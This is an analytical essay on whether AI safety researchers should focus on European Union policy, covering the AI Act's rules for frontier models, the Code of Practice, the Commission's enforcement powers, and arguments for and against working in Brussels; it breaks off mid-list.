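# Should AI safety researchers focus on European Union policy?

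## The choice, and what EU AI policy consists of

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 countries with about 450 million inhabitants. Since 2024 it has had a general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually known as the AI Act. Part of that law covers the most capable AI models if they are offered in the EU, wherever their makers are based. Most of these makers are in the United States, and the other main centre is China. People who work on AI safety (here, preventing catastrophes from advanced AI) have argued for years over whether to devote their careers and money to policy in Brussels or in Washington, London or Beijing.

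A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ on the exact threshold.

### What there is to decide

Individuals and organizations make this choice separately, as when a law graduate picks a first job, a researcher decides what to work on next year, or a foundation awards a grant. Each needs to know how much one more person, year of work or grant would add in a given place, beyond what others already do there.

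The answer can be a share, so a foundation might conclude that a quarter of its policy money belongs in Europe. That would not mean that every individual should spend a quarter of the week on the EU. Most people have to pick one capital to work in, because contacts and expertise take years to build. Two people who agree on all the evidence can still rightly choose different places. For example, a Dutch competition lawyer has options in Brussels that an American engineer lacks, and the reverse is true in Washington.

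Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the claim that EU policy matters for how AI turns out with the claim that working on EU policy is valuable. A reader pointed out the difference in the comments on a 2022 forum post, and the post's author agreed and changed the title. The first claim supports the second, because people who shape a rule have more effect when companies worldwide follow it. But the work can also be valuable for reasons that are no evidence of the EU's influence on AI. For example, someone who trains in EU policy can later move to animal welfare or development aid, which is a fair reason to take the job. The EU could also matter a great deal and still be a poor place for one more person, if plenty of capable people already work there or if outsiders cannot influence the decisions.

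The two claims are easy to confuse. If EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, as some people worry, then those rules affect who builds advanced AI first, and someone in Brussels who could prevent a bad rule would be doing useful work. Yet the people who raise this worry count it as a reason not to work on the EU.

People who compare problems in this way usually do it under four headings:

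- Importance is how much is at stake.
- Tractability is how far added effort changes the outcome.
- Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to the problem, and so how much one more can add.
- Personal fit is how well a person's citizenship, languages, training and contacts suit a given role.

The value of one more person working on a problem is the product of its importance, tractability and neglectedness: the value of solving it, the share of it that one per cent more effort would solve, and the percentage by which that person raises the total effort. Suppose success in Washington is worth four times as much as success in Brussels, effort is equally productive in both, and 400 people work on the problem in Washington against 40 in Brussels. One more person raises the effort by 0.25 per cent in Washington and by 2.5 per cent in Brussels. The products are 1 and 2.5,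 so the extra person adds more value in Brussels. If effort in Brussels were only a quarter as productive, its product would fall to about 0.6, and the extra person would add more value in Washington. Nobody knows the real inputs this precisely, but the example shows why the choice can't be settled just by pointing out that the companies are American or that few people work on the EU.

The answer for each person also depends on personal fit and counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened anyway. Taking a job in Brussels adds little if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken it, even if the job is influential.

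### How the EU makes rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is led by appointed commissioners and staffed by a permanent civil service. It drafts nearly all proposals for EU law. Each proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both approve the same text. Negotiators from the three bodies usually work out the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues.

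The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, shows the whole route. It lists a Commission proposal, transmission to the national parliaments, opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory committees, and then the "ordinary legislative procedure", the official name for the back-and-forth between Parliament and Council. This can take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text is dated 13 June 2024.

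According to the same preamble, the AI Act's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its single market. This helps explain why the Act works like product safety law, with most of its duties for makers starting when a company puts a product on the European market, and why national security stays with the member states. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies directly, without each country having to pass its own version.

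After the politicians have voted, officials and experts settle much of what a company must do. The Commission adopts implementing acts, which fill in procedures, and delegated acts, which can change details such as a numerical threshold. It also issues guidelines on how it interprets the law. For technical requirements, the EU relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that complies with a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, so the engineers who draft the standard have a large say in what compliance means. Until a standard exists, a code of practice can stand in for it.

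National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but general-purpose models are an exception. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over them and exercises it through the AI Office, its own department for AI. For anyone worried about frontier developers, the AI Office in Brussels therefore matters more than the 27 sets of national authorities.

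### The rules for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets credit, are the next level down. Few people enter AI safety because of these rules. The rules for frontier developers are in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rough threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training for a model to be large enough to count.

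Every developer of such a model has some basic duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, lists four:

- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities;
- give usable information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform other companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and other key information public. This exemption does not cover the most capable models.

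The legal name for those is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category in one of two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as the field advances. Or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve, and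 it will probably need to, since training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The European Commission's plain-language definition of a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with equivalent impact. The legal definition is wider and vaguer, and its wording does not limit it to catastrophes. It covers significant effects on the EU market due to a model's reach, as well as actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

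Developers of models in this category must notify the Commission, and they take on four further duties under *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.
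- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The law also defines "serious incident", and the definition is broad. In the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, the term covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law.

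The four duties take up only a few lines of legal text and leave much open, including how much testing is enough and which risks a developer must look for. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, supplies much of this detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission (2025) describes the safety and security chapter as concrete state-of-the-art practices that developers of systemic-risk models can rely on to comply with the Act. Until a harmonised standard takes over the Code's role, a developer that declines to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the Article 55 duties, which still apply to it.

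The safety chapter brings the vocabulary of AI safety into EU law, or at least close to it. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a developer must always assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

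For each risk, the developer estimates likelihood and severity and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds mitigations and reassesses the risk until it is. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who judges what is acceptable, which is initially the developer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the Code improves on earlier company practice by making developers search more broadly for risks. They have to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as the tools it can reach), as well as its raw capabilities.

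In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They accept that models should be evaluated throughout their lives and that signatories must keep checking whether their mitigations work.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission's leverage comes from its power to act against developers who break the rules. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

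Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can request the documentation a developer has drawn up and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

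The extent of that access became clear only in July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. On paper, this is remarkably broad access for a public authority.

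*Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation measures if, after an evaluation, it has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds, at first glance, an infringement that risks serious damage, it can order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market.

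The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover under €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information, refusing access, or ignoring a requested measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, is 7 per cent or €35 million, more than twice the maximum for skipping the safety testing of a frontier model.

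### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, negotiators settled this clause in the last stage of the trilogues, and national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. Because the clause says "exclusively", a developer who sells a model to the European public does not escape the rules by also selling it to an army. But a secret military project in the United States or China would fall outside the Act even without the clause, because nobody would offer the result for sale in Europe.

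The other large exclusion is research, and it is the more awkward one for AI safety. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as the European Commission repeats in its FAQ. A frontier developer may run its most capable model internally well before releasing it. A rule that begins at market release does not cover that period, when thieves could steal the model or it could act against its developers' intentions.

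The size of the gap depends on how one reads the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act could be read more broadly still, because the scientific exemption requires research to be the *sole* purpose, and a model that also writes the company's commercial software has another purpose. But the Act's definitions of placing on the market and putting into service both refer to the Union, and a model that never leaves a data centre in Texas and serves no European customer is hard to fit under either. The text alone does not settle these cases. The gap is smaller for models that later go on sale in Europe, since Article 55 covers risks from development and the Code extends evaluation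 to the whole life of the model.

### The debate by date

Europe's role in AI safety became a separate topic in 2019, when a forum post discussed how Europe might matter for AI governance. The AI Act had not yet been proposed.

Another post, from early 2022, set out arguments for and against working on EU policy without weighing them. By then the Commission had made its proposal, and the Council had only just added general-purpose AI to its draft. Its author expected the negotiations to last until about 2023 and described them as a rare chance to shape definitions that might bind the industry for decades. Aird's *Should you focus on the EU if you're interested in AI governance* then collected links to what people had written on the question. He called the list a quick, low-effort job and last edited it on 3 January 2023. All of these contributions were, in effect, forecasts about a law that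 was still being written.

The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year, according to legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Code of Practice followed in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

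## The case for concentrating on the EU

Most of the writing in favour of EU work comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their time and money where they do the most good. A forum user known as Nicolas collected arguments on both sides in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022). Aird's *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022) covers ways EU law might affect AI. The most recent appeal, *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), is by several people who work or have worked at the European Commission.

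None of these authors sets out the whole argument from beginning to end. Pieced together, it goes like this:

1. EU rules affect the companies most likely to build dangerous AI.
2. Those rules deal with catastrophic risks.
3. One more person can change what the rules demand or how officials apply them.
4. The same person would achieve less anywhere else.

Nicolas and Aird give most of the reasons to think the rules reach far enough. The Commission staff vouch for the content of the rules and for how much one person can do. Hardly anyone argues at length that the EU is a better choice than other places. The case for concentrating on the EU needs all four claims, because a well-written rule does nothing if it doesn't apply to the companies that matter, and an influential job in Brussels is still the wrong choice for someone who could do twice as much in Washington.

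Supporters also argue that early rules last for decades, that European politics favours caution, that safety-minded people have little influence inside AI companies, and that people who take part now gain standing for later decisions. These points strengthen the case, but it could be made without them.

### How EU rules might reach developers elsewhere

Nicolas put the Brussels Effect first. EU rules can spread beyond the EU, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other governments adopt similar laws. If this happens with AI, someone who improves an EU rule also improves the rules that apply elsewhere. Nicolas thought the early research suggested that it would happen. He argued separately that the EU can spread technical standards and norms through the G7, the G20 and other forums it belongs to, even if no other country copies its laws.

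Aird distinguished four routes by which EU policy could influence AI in the United States, China or the United Kingdom:

- The Brussels Effect.
- Copying for other reasons. Officials abroad may borrow an EU text because they are busy, lack expertise, prefer something already tried, or want someone else to blame if it fails.
- Shifting norms. The EU can make a policy look like what sensible governments do, and its diplomats can press others to follow.
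- A testing ground. People abroad can learn from the EU's experience which rules work, what side effects they have and who gets angry about them.

These routes fail under different conditions. Companies can apply an EU rule worldwide without any foreign government's help, but they will do so only if one global policy is cheaper or easier than two. Copying requires a foreign legislature willing to pass a similar law. The testing ground requires only that someone abroad pays attention, and that person can learn even from a bad EU rule. So a critic has to show more than that US lawmakers will never copy EU rules. But a lesson from the EU is worth much less than a rule that companies already follow, because someone in Washington still has to get a law passed.

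Aird noticed that newcomers tend to talk only about the Brussels Effect, while people who know the subject better also give significant weight to the other three routes, as he did. A reviewer of his draft added that an absence of EU policy would also have effects, because governments with good policies might lack a strong ally without a common European position.

EU law could also matter because of developers inside the EU. Aird listed three scenarios: a European developer leads the field, it follows closely enough to affect how the leader behaves, or it is one of perhaps three to ten developers that all matter. The third is more likely if takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) is slow and no single company gets far ahead. Aird thought the law's influence abroad was the more important consideration, but he had not seen anyone analyse the scenarios carefully.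 One commenter on Nicolas's post said that a few unusual founders might be enough to create a European DeepMind, and that DeepMind itself must have seemed about as unlikely in England.

Aird wrote that he only wanted to make the possible reasons for focusing on the EU clearer, and he was not recommending that people do so. He thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention from people in AI governance. His list is consistent with that view, because it covers how much EU policy matters, not how much one more person would add.

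### What Commission staff say one person can do

The case also rests on the claims that EU rules address the right risks and that one more person can affect those rules. The best evidence comes from Commission staff, who describe the AI Act as the only comprehensive AI law in any major jurisdiction. They treat the safety chapter of the Code of Practice as compulsory for any company offering a frontier model in the EU. Only the underlying legal duties are compulsory, but they do cover catastrophic risks.

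The same authors say that even fairly junior officials can make highly influential decisions, especially when a question is technical and no politician has taken an interest. One of their examples is what kind of evaluation frontier developers must run. They add that in some posts, an official has almost sole control over entire chapters of a legislative proposal. This first-hand testimony deserves some weight, but it comes from people who are trying to recruit colleagues, and they don't describe a particular evaluation that a junior official added or saved.

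Proponents acknowledge that most jobs at the Commission have fairly low impact, and that a job's impact depends less on rank than on the "unit", the small division where a person works. Outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter, and people's first unit tends to determine where they go later. The argument therefore works only if a newcomer reaches one of a small number of high-impact posts.

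Officials also keep their discretion only while a question stays technical. The paper's own counterexample is animal welfare, where the Commission dropped a large reform in 2023 after farmers protested in Brussels. Decisions about American AI companies could easily become political in the same way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. An AI Office official might choose the right evaluation to demand and then find her superiors reluctant to press for the results.

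The authors also argue that few people with these concerns work inside the institutions, and guess that most policy areas have only one or two. They infer that someone who joins will often have an entirely counterfactual impact, because the person who would have got the job instead has different values. This seems too optimistic for the AI Office. A competent engineer who has never heard of effective altruism may still worry about biological weapons, and under the Code she is supposed to. The newcomer's decisions could differ a great deal from hers on questions the rules barely cover, but hardly at all on others.

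### Why Brussels and not somewhere else

Supporters of EU work seldom compare it with work elsewhere, though their conclusion depends on that comparison. *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* (2022), by the forum user JOMG_Monnet, explicitly leaves it out, even for EU citizens who could do either. In *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, Chiara calls for a stronger European policy community to complement American and British efforts, which is a reason for some people to work on Europe, but not for everyone to do so. In *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, Torges (2019) considered general reasons for preferring Europe, such as the size of its economy and its weight in international bodies, and found them fairly weak. He thought the best case rested on personal fit, partly because many US government jobs are open only to US citizens.

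Torges wrote before the AI Act existed. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, tlevin (2023), in *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, thought the case for working on EU policy had become stronger relative to Washington. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. He urged people to re-examine the conventional view that a policy career in Washington does more good even for Europeans, but he stopped short of telling everyone to move.

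The closest thing to a direct comparison is in the comments on Nicolas's post, where a reader objected that governing AGI may require speed and that the EU is slow. Nicolas accepted that the US government has the advantage if action is needed within three to six months, because a president can issue executive orders. Over longer periods, he argued, the legislature matters more, and Congress had been deadlocked for 12 years while the EU had passed technology laws with relative ease. He hoped that by the time an emergency came, a regulator with long experience of auditing AI companies would already exist.

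Together with what the Commission staff say, this is a reasonable argument for focusing on the EU. One more researcher in Brussels helps to apply a law that already binds the companies, while one in Washington may spend years on a bill that never passes. But a federal law would bind developers where they train their models, including models they never sell in Europe. The argument therefore works only if the better chance of having an effect in Brussels makes up for the narrower reach of EU law.

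### The supporting arguments

Nicolas argued that legal definitions of terms such as "accuracy", "robustness" and "general purpose" could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years, because the EU is slow to replace laws. How much this durability matters depends on when dangerous AI systems arrive. A good rule has to survive only two years if they arrive in 2028, but if they arrive in 2045, work on today's rules will matter only if later lawmakers haven't replaced them by then.

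He gave three reasons why European politics might favour caution. European consumers demand more trustworthy products. The EU treaties contain the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a possible harm before it is fully proven. And because Europe lags behind in AI, it has an incentive to slow the leaders down with demanding rules.

The last of these is the weakest, since a country that has fallen behind may prefer to catch up. In November 2023 France and Germany wanted to remove the rules for general-purpose models from the Act, which a commenter on tlevin's post attributed to lobbying by two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The rules survived, but the mood has since changed. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* connects the Commission's decision to abandon an AI Liability Directive with a declining appetite for regulation, and attributes it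 to disagreement more than to any organised campaign against rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the EU to combine rigorous standards with an aggressive industrial policy and to foster its own AI champions. A government with a political or financial stake in the race will find it harder to be cautious. The case for EU work doesn't depend on Europe being cautious, however, because people who can defend the rules may be more useful there than before if support for the rules is weakening.

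Nicolas questioned how much influence safety researchers could have inside AI companies, pointing out that DeepMind had failed to win independence from Google and that important safety staff had left OpenAI. He also doubted that anyone could know in advance which of dozens of projects would matter. These are reasons to work on policy instead of joining a company, but they support policy work in Washington and London as much as in Brussels.

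The argument about standing is that credibility, contacts and expertise take years to build, and that people involved in today's decisions will be obvious candidates to help with later ones. If people worried about AGI stay away, others will gain that standing. In at least one encouraging case, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge for many years, chairs the Scientific Panel that supports the AI Office (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

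It is less clear whether standing gained in EU policy carries over to other fields and regions. One commenter on the 2022 post described a halo effect, in which officials who know AI come to be seen as experts on other technologies. Nicolas agreed about the prestige but replied that contacts and knowledge of a region do not transfer. If the EU turned out not to matter much for AI, a reputation in Brussels would therefore be worth less than one in Washington or Beijing. The argument from standing depends on the EU's influence over AI.

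### Whether the chance has passed

The 2022 case depended heavily on the law still being unsettled. At the end of 2023, a commenter called "constructive" objected to tlevin that the EU now offered less leverage because the Act was mostly settled, while American policy was still uncertain and so offered more. tlevin replied that the Act leaves many important details to standards bodies and the authorities that implement it. That spring, he had been pleased to learn that the Act might cover the systems that worried him most. By the third quarter, he thought much of the value would come from implementation, because the same words could either require measures that reduce the risks or merely impose costs on companies without addressing the most important problems.

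The commenter was partly right. Some choices did close in 2023, and no official can interpret away the exclusion of military systems. But a striking amount was still undecided three years later:

- **Implementation.** Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google and Meta AI*, found in October that some of the procedural rules for investigations were still a draft. They would settle, among other things, which investigative steps restart the five-year limit on fines.
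- **Guidance.** *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act* mentions technical standards and guidelines as texts that officials and experts could update over time.
- **Enforcement.** According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Those on safety covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.
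- **Revision.** As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts, lawmakers also used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

Technical judgement matters most directly in enforcement, where someone has to decide what to ask a developer about its external evaluations and recognise a poor answer. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, so people can contribute to this work without becoming civil servants.

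Technical standards support the case less clearly. *European standardization in flux* (2026) argues that the EU has strong reasons to delegate detailed technical rules to private bodies and equally strong political reasons to keep control of them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the present design risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. Large companies can send whole teams to the drafting committees, while academics and campaigners struggle to find the time. A lone safety researcher may provide expertise the committees lack, or may lose every argument to people who can attend every meeting.

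Supporters also can't give full weight to both the permanence of EU rules and the opportunity to change them. If early definitions last for decades, people who arrive after the law has passed have missed the best chance to influence it. Reopening the Act every few years would give latecomers plenty to do, but their achievements might not last either. The Omnibus came only two years after the Act entered into force, which suggests that the 2022 estimate of 15 to 30 years was too high for at least some provisions. Supporters can still argue that basic categories outlast dates and procedures.

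Advocates of EU work have named more than one moment as decisive. Nicolas pointed to the negotiations. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* (2024), written by an anonymous insider, called the AI Office the largest opportunity and said people should join as soon as it opened because early choices would stick. In July 2026 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had joined others in calling for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". These claims concern different decisions, so all of them may be true. But six months from the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 is 2 February 2027. Someone who starts looking for a job in Brussels in December 2026 will probably arrive after that, so their influence would depend on later cases and the next revision of the law.

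## The case for putting most effort elsewhere

Some sceptics argue that work on EU rules has little effect on how advanced AI turns out, and may even do harm. Torges made a milder argument in 2019, that there is no general reason to focus on Europe, although doing so can still be the right choice for particular people.

Many of the harsher arguments come from Nicolas. In *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* he tried to make the case against as strong as he could, though he disagreed with two of its arguments and believed that the EU mattered. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues from conviction in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that "middle powers", such as the European countries, can no longer influence how American companies develop frontier AI, and that safety advocates damage their own cause by trying.

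### Why work on EU rules might change little

The simplest objection is that Europe builds very little advanced AI. Nicolas cited a count of 74 projects aiming at AGI, of which only 10 were in the EU, and those had far less money than the leaders. Around the same time, the website Disfold listed 30 heavily funded AI start-ups, of which 16 were in the United States, 9 in China, 3 in the UK and none in the EU. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) still find a gap in *The AI race*, which gives 40 foundation models for the United States, 15 for China and 3 for all of Europe.

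Nicolas assumes that the EU's influence over AI shrinks with its share of the companies, patents and researchers. That seems right for research funding, since a government mostly shapes the work it pays for. It is less obvious for product rules, which apply to a developer because it has customers in Europe. Europe could have no frontier developer and still be a market that an American company would hate to lose. Weiler (2026) makes a related objection in *Europe 2031*, her reply to a scenario of the same name. She argues that people who picture AI as a race rank countries on a single scale, and so overlook Europe's market, its industry and ASML, the Dutch company whose chipmaking machines both the US and China need.

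Timing is a more serious problem. Nicolas thought EU law would matter least if AGI arrived within about five years, before the rules had much influence, or after more than 40, when later events would have outweighed their effects. His five-year period ends in early 2027, only months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. That leaves little time for the rules to change how companies do research.

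Leicht adds that the AI Act preserves the assumptions of 2023 while the technology changes. This is a fair criticism of the fixed parts of the law, but the definition of a systemic-risk model changes with the field. Leicht also concedes that the Act's weaknesses apply least to its rules for general-purpose models, and he calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool for implementing those rules.

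He mainly doubts that the EU has the power to enforce its rules. If a requirement ever became a burden, he expects the developer to get around it with the US administration's help. He also questions what the effort achieved, since California now has its own frontier AI law, SB 53, and he is unsure how much the EU's transparency rules add to it. That comparison relies on hindsight, because the Code came out before California passed its law, and its drafters could not count on that law passing. The Commission also has powers beyond transparency, such as demanding access to a model's weights, but they achieve little if it is never willing to use them.

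Leicht thinks this will get worse because a law that uses a consumer market to steer foreign companies works best the first time, when mid-level officials settle the details and few others are watching. By the time politicians object, companies have already adapted and the rules are hard to remove. He sees the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as perhaps the success story. Politicians object sooner to each later attempt.

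*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, which Commission staff wrote to recruit others, partly supports this argument. It also says that officials have most freedom on questions that no politician cares about, but it differs from Leicht on whether frontier AI is still such a question. Leicht seems right that it is not, at least for any decision that would cost an American company a lot of money.

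Other arguments go too far. In October 2025, Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* suggested that geopolitics had reversed the EU's influence abroad, partly because the rollout of the AI Act seemed to be on hold. But the eventual delay did not cover the rules for frontier developers.

The military objection is narrower and harder to answer. The EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon or the National Security Agency, and it would be nearly irrelevant if a body like that built AGI. Nicolas could imagine civilian norms influencing military engineers but knew of no precedent. *AI governance career paths for Europeans*, a 2020 forum post, predicts that NATO will matter more than the EU for military AI, and that national governments will make the decisions in either case. A German worried about military AGI should therefore consider ministries in Berlin before the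 European Commission.

Nicolas's last argument was that the EU might fall apart. Past crises had mostly strengthened it, but he attributed that to leaders who happened to respond well. He thought EU law would at least survive in national law. That is doubtful for the AI Act, because it is a regulation that applies directly rather than through national law. When the UK left, its Parliament had to pass a statute to keep such regulations in force. Still, the EU seems much less likely to break up than to lose the will to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that the EU could lose its regulatory influence through its turn towards deregulation, without becoming any less dependent on foreign technology.

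Another objection is that a neglected field can be a hard place to work. In 2022, Nicolas counted about five full-time people from effective altruism working on EU AI governance. A sixth could be very valuable for that reason, but could also find no stable employer, no colleagues to learn from and no network, while Washington and the UK already had well-funded research centres. Candidates stayed away because funders weren't investing, and funders had reason to hold back because so few people could spend the money well. This was a good reason for caution then, but it has weakened. In 2026, someone who had helped run the movement's Brussels socials since 2016 remembered early complaints that almost no one did EU policy, and thought there might now be as many policy people as everyone else combined.

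### Torges's milder case

Torges gave little weight to Europe's size and standing because they are only indirect evidence of who builds AI, and anyone who has direct evidence can use that instead. In 2019, the direct evidence pointed first to the United States and then to China.

Torges thought direct influence over existing developers mattered most, and was especially interested in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Brexit ended any influence the EU had over DeepMind as a company based in a member state. But Torges also counted regulation of multinational companies as direct influence, and asked how likely such regulation was. The EU has since passed it in the AI Act, so by his own ranking the EU deserves a higher rating today than he gave it.

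That leaves personal fit as the strongest reason, and what it favours depends on the person. An American normally can't get a job at the Commission, which hires EU citizens, and would give up an advantage at home that most foreigners would need years to acquire. *The US AI policy landscape*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says readers could have an outsized impact in US policy. An American could still do research that informs European standards, or handle EU compliance at a frontier company, but would need an unusual background for either to be better than the options in Washington.

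Europeans also face obstacles to working in the US government. According to *AI governance career paths for Europeans*, they first need an employer willing to sponsor a visa or green card, then citizenship after roughly six to ten years, and for many of the relevant jobs a security clearance. Someone who started in December 2026 would become eligible between 2032 and 2036, too late for anyone who expects the crucial decisions before then. The same post rated the average career in US national security policy above one in EU regulation of commercial AI, but only weakly, and before the Commission had proposed the AI Act.

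Suppose a job in Washington does four times as much good as one in Brussels, and a Dane has a one-in-ten chance of getting it. She should prefer Brussels if her chance of a good job there is above 40 per cent. EU citizenship alone doesn't give her that chance. When the Commission opened its main entry-level competition in February 2026, an estimate posted alongside *More EAs should consider working for the EU* put the chance of reaching the reserve list at around 5 per cent, and the chance of recruitment from the list at about a third. Traineeships, temporary contracts and think tanks offer other ways in, but a European who would struggle to enter the Brussels institutions has less reason to stay than Torges's argument suggests.

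Personal fit matters less to a foundation than to an individual researcher, because a foundation can pay Americans to work in Washington and Belgians to work in Brussels. It has to ask which group has the better unfunded projects.

### Do EU rules hold back American developers more than Chinese ones?

Some sceptics fear that EU rules will do harm because they work. As Nicolas laid out the argument, American technology companies earn a lot in Europe and have to comply there, while Chinese companies earn most of their revenue at home. Safety rules that slow down research would therefore slow the Americans more, making China more likely to build the first controllable AGI.

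The current version of this argument comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much European technology regulation. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) points out that US companies have paid 83 per cent of all GDPR fines. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, covers five American companies as "gatekeepers" but only one Chinese service. These figures show who bears the cost of European privacy and competition law, but they are weak evidence about AI safety rules. ITIF also warns of AI Act fines of up to 7 per cent of global revenue, but that maximum does not apply to the rules for frontier models.

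The argument needs four premises:

1. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, is easy.
2. EU rules slow down research, and don't just delay products.
3. Chinese developers depend less on European sales than American ones do.
4. The world is better off if an American developer gets there first.

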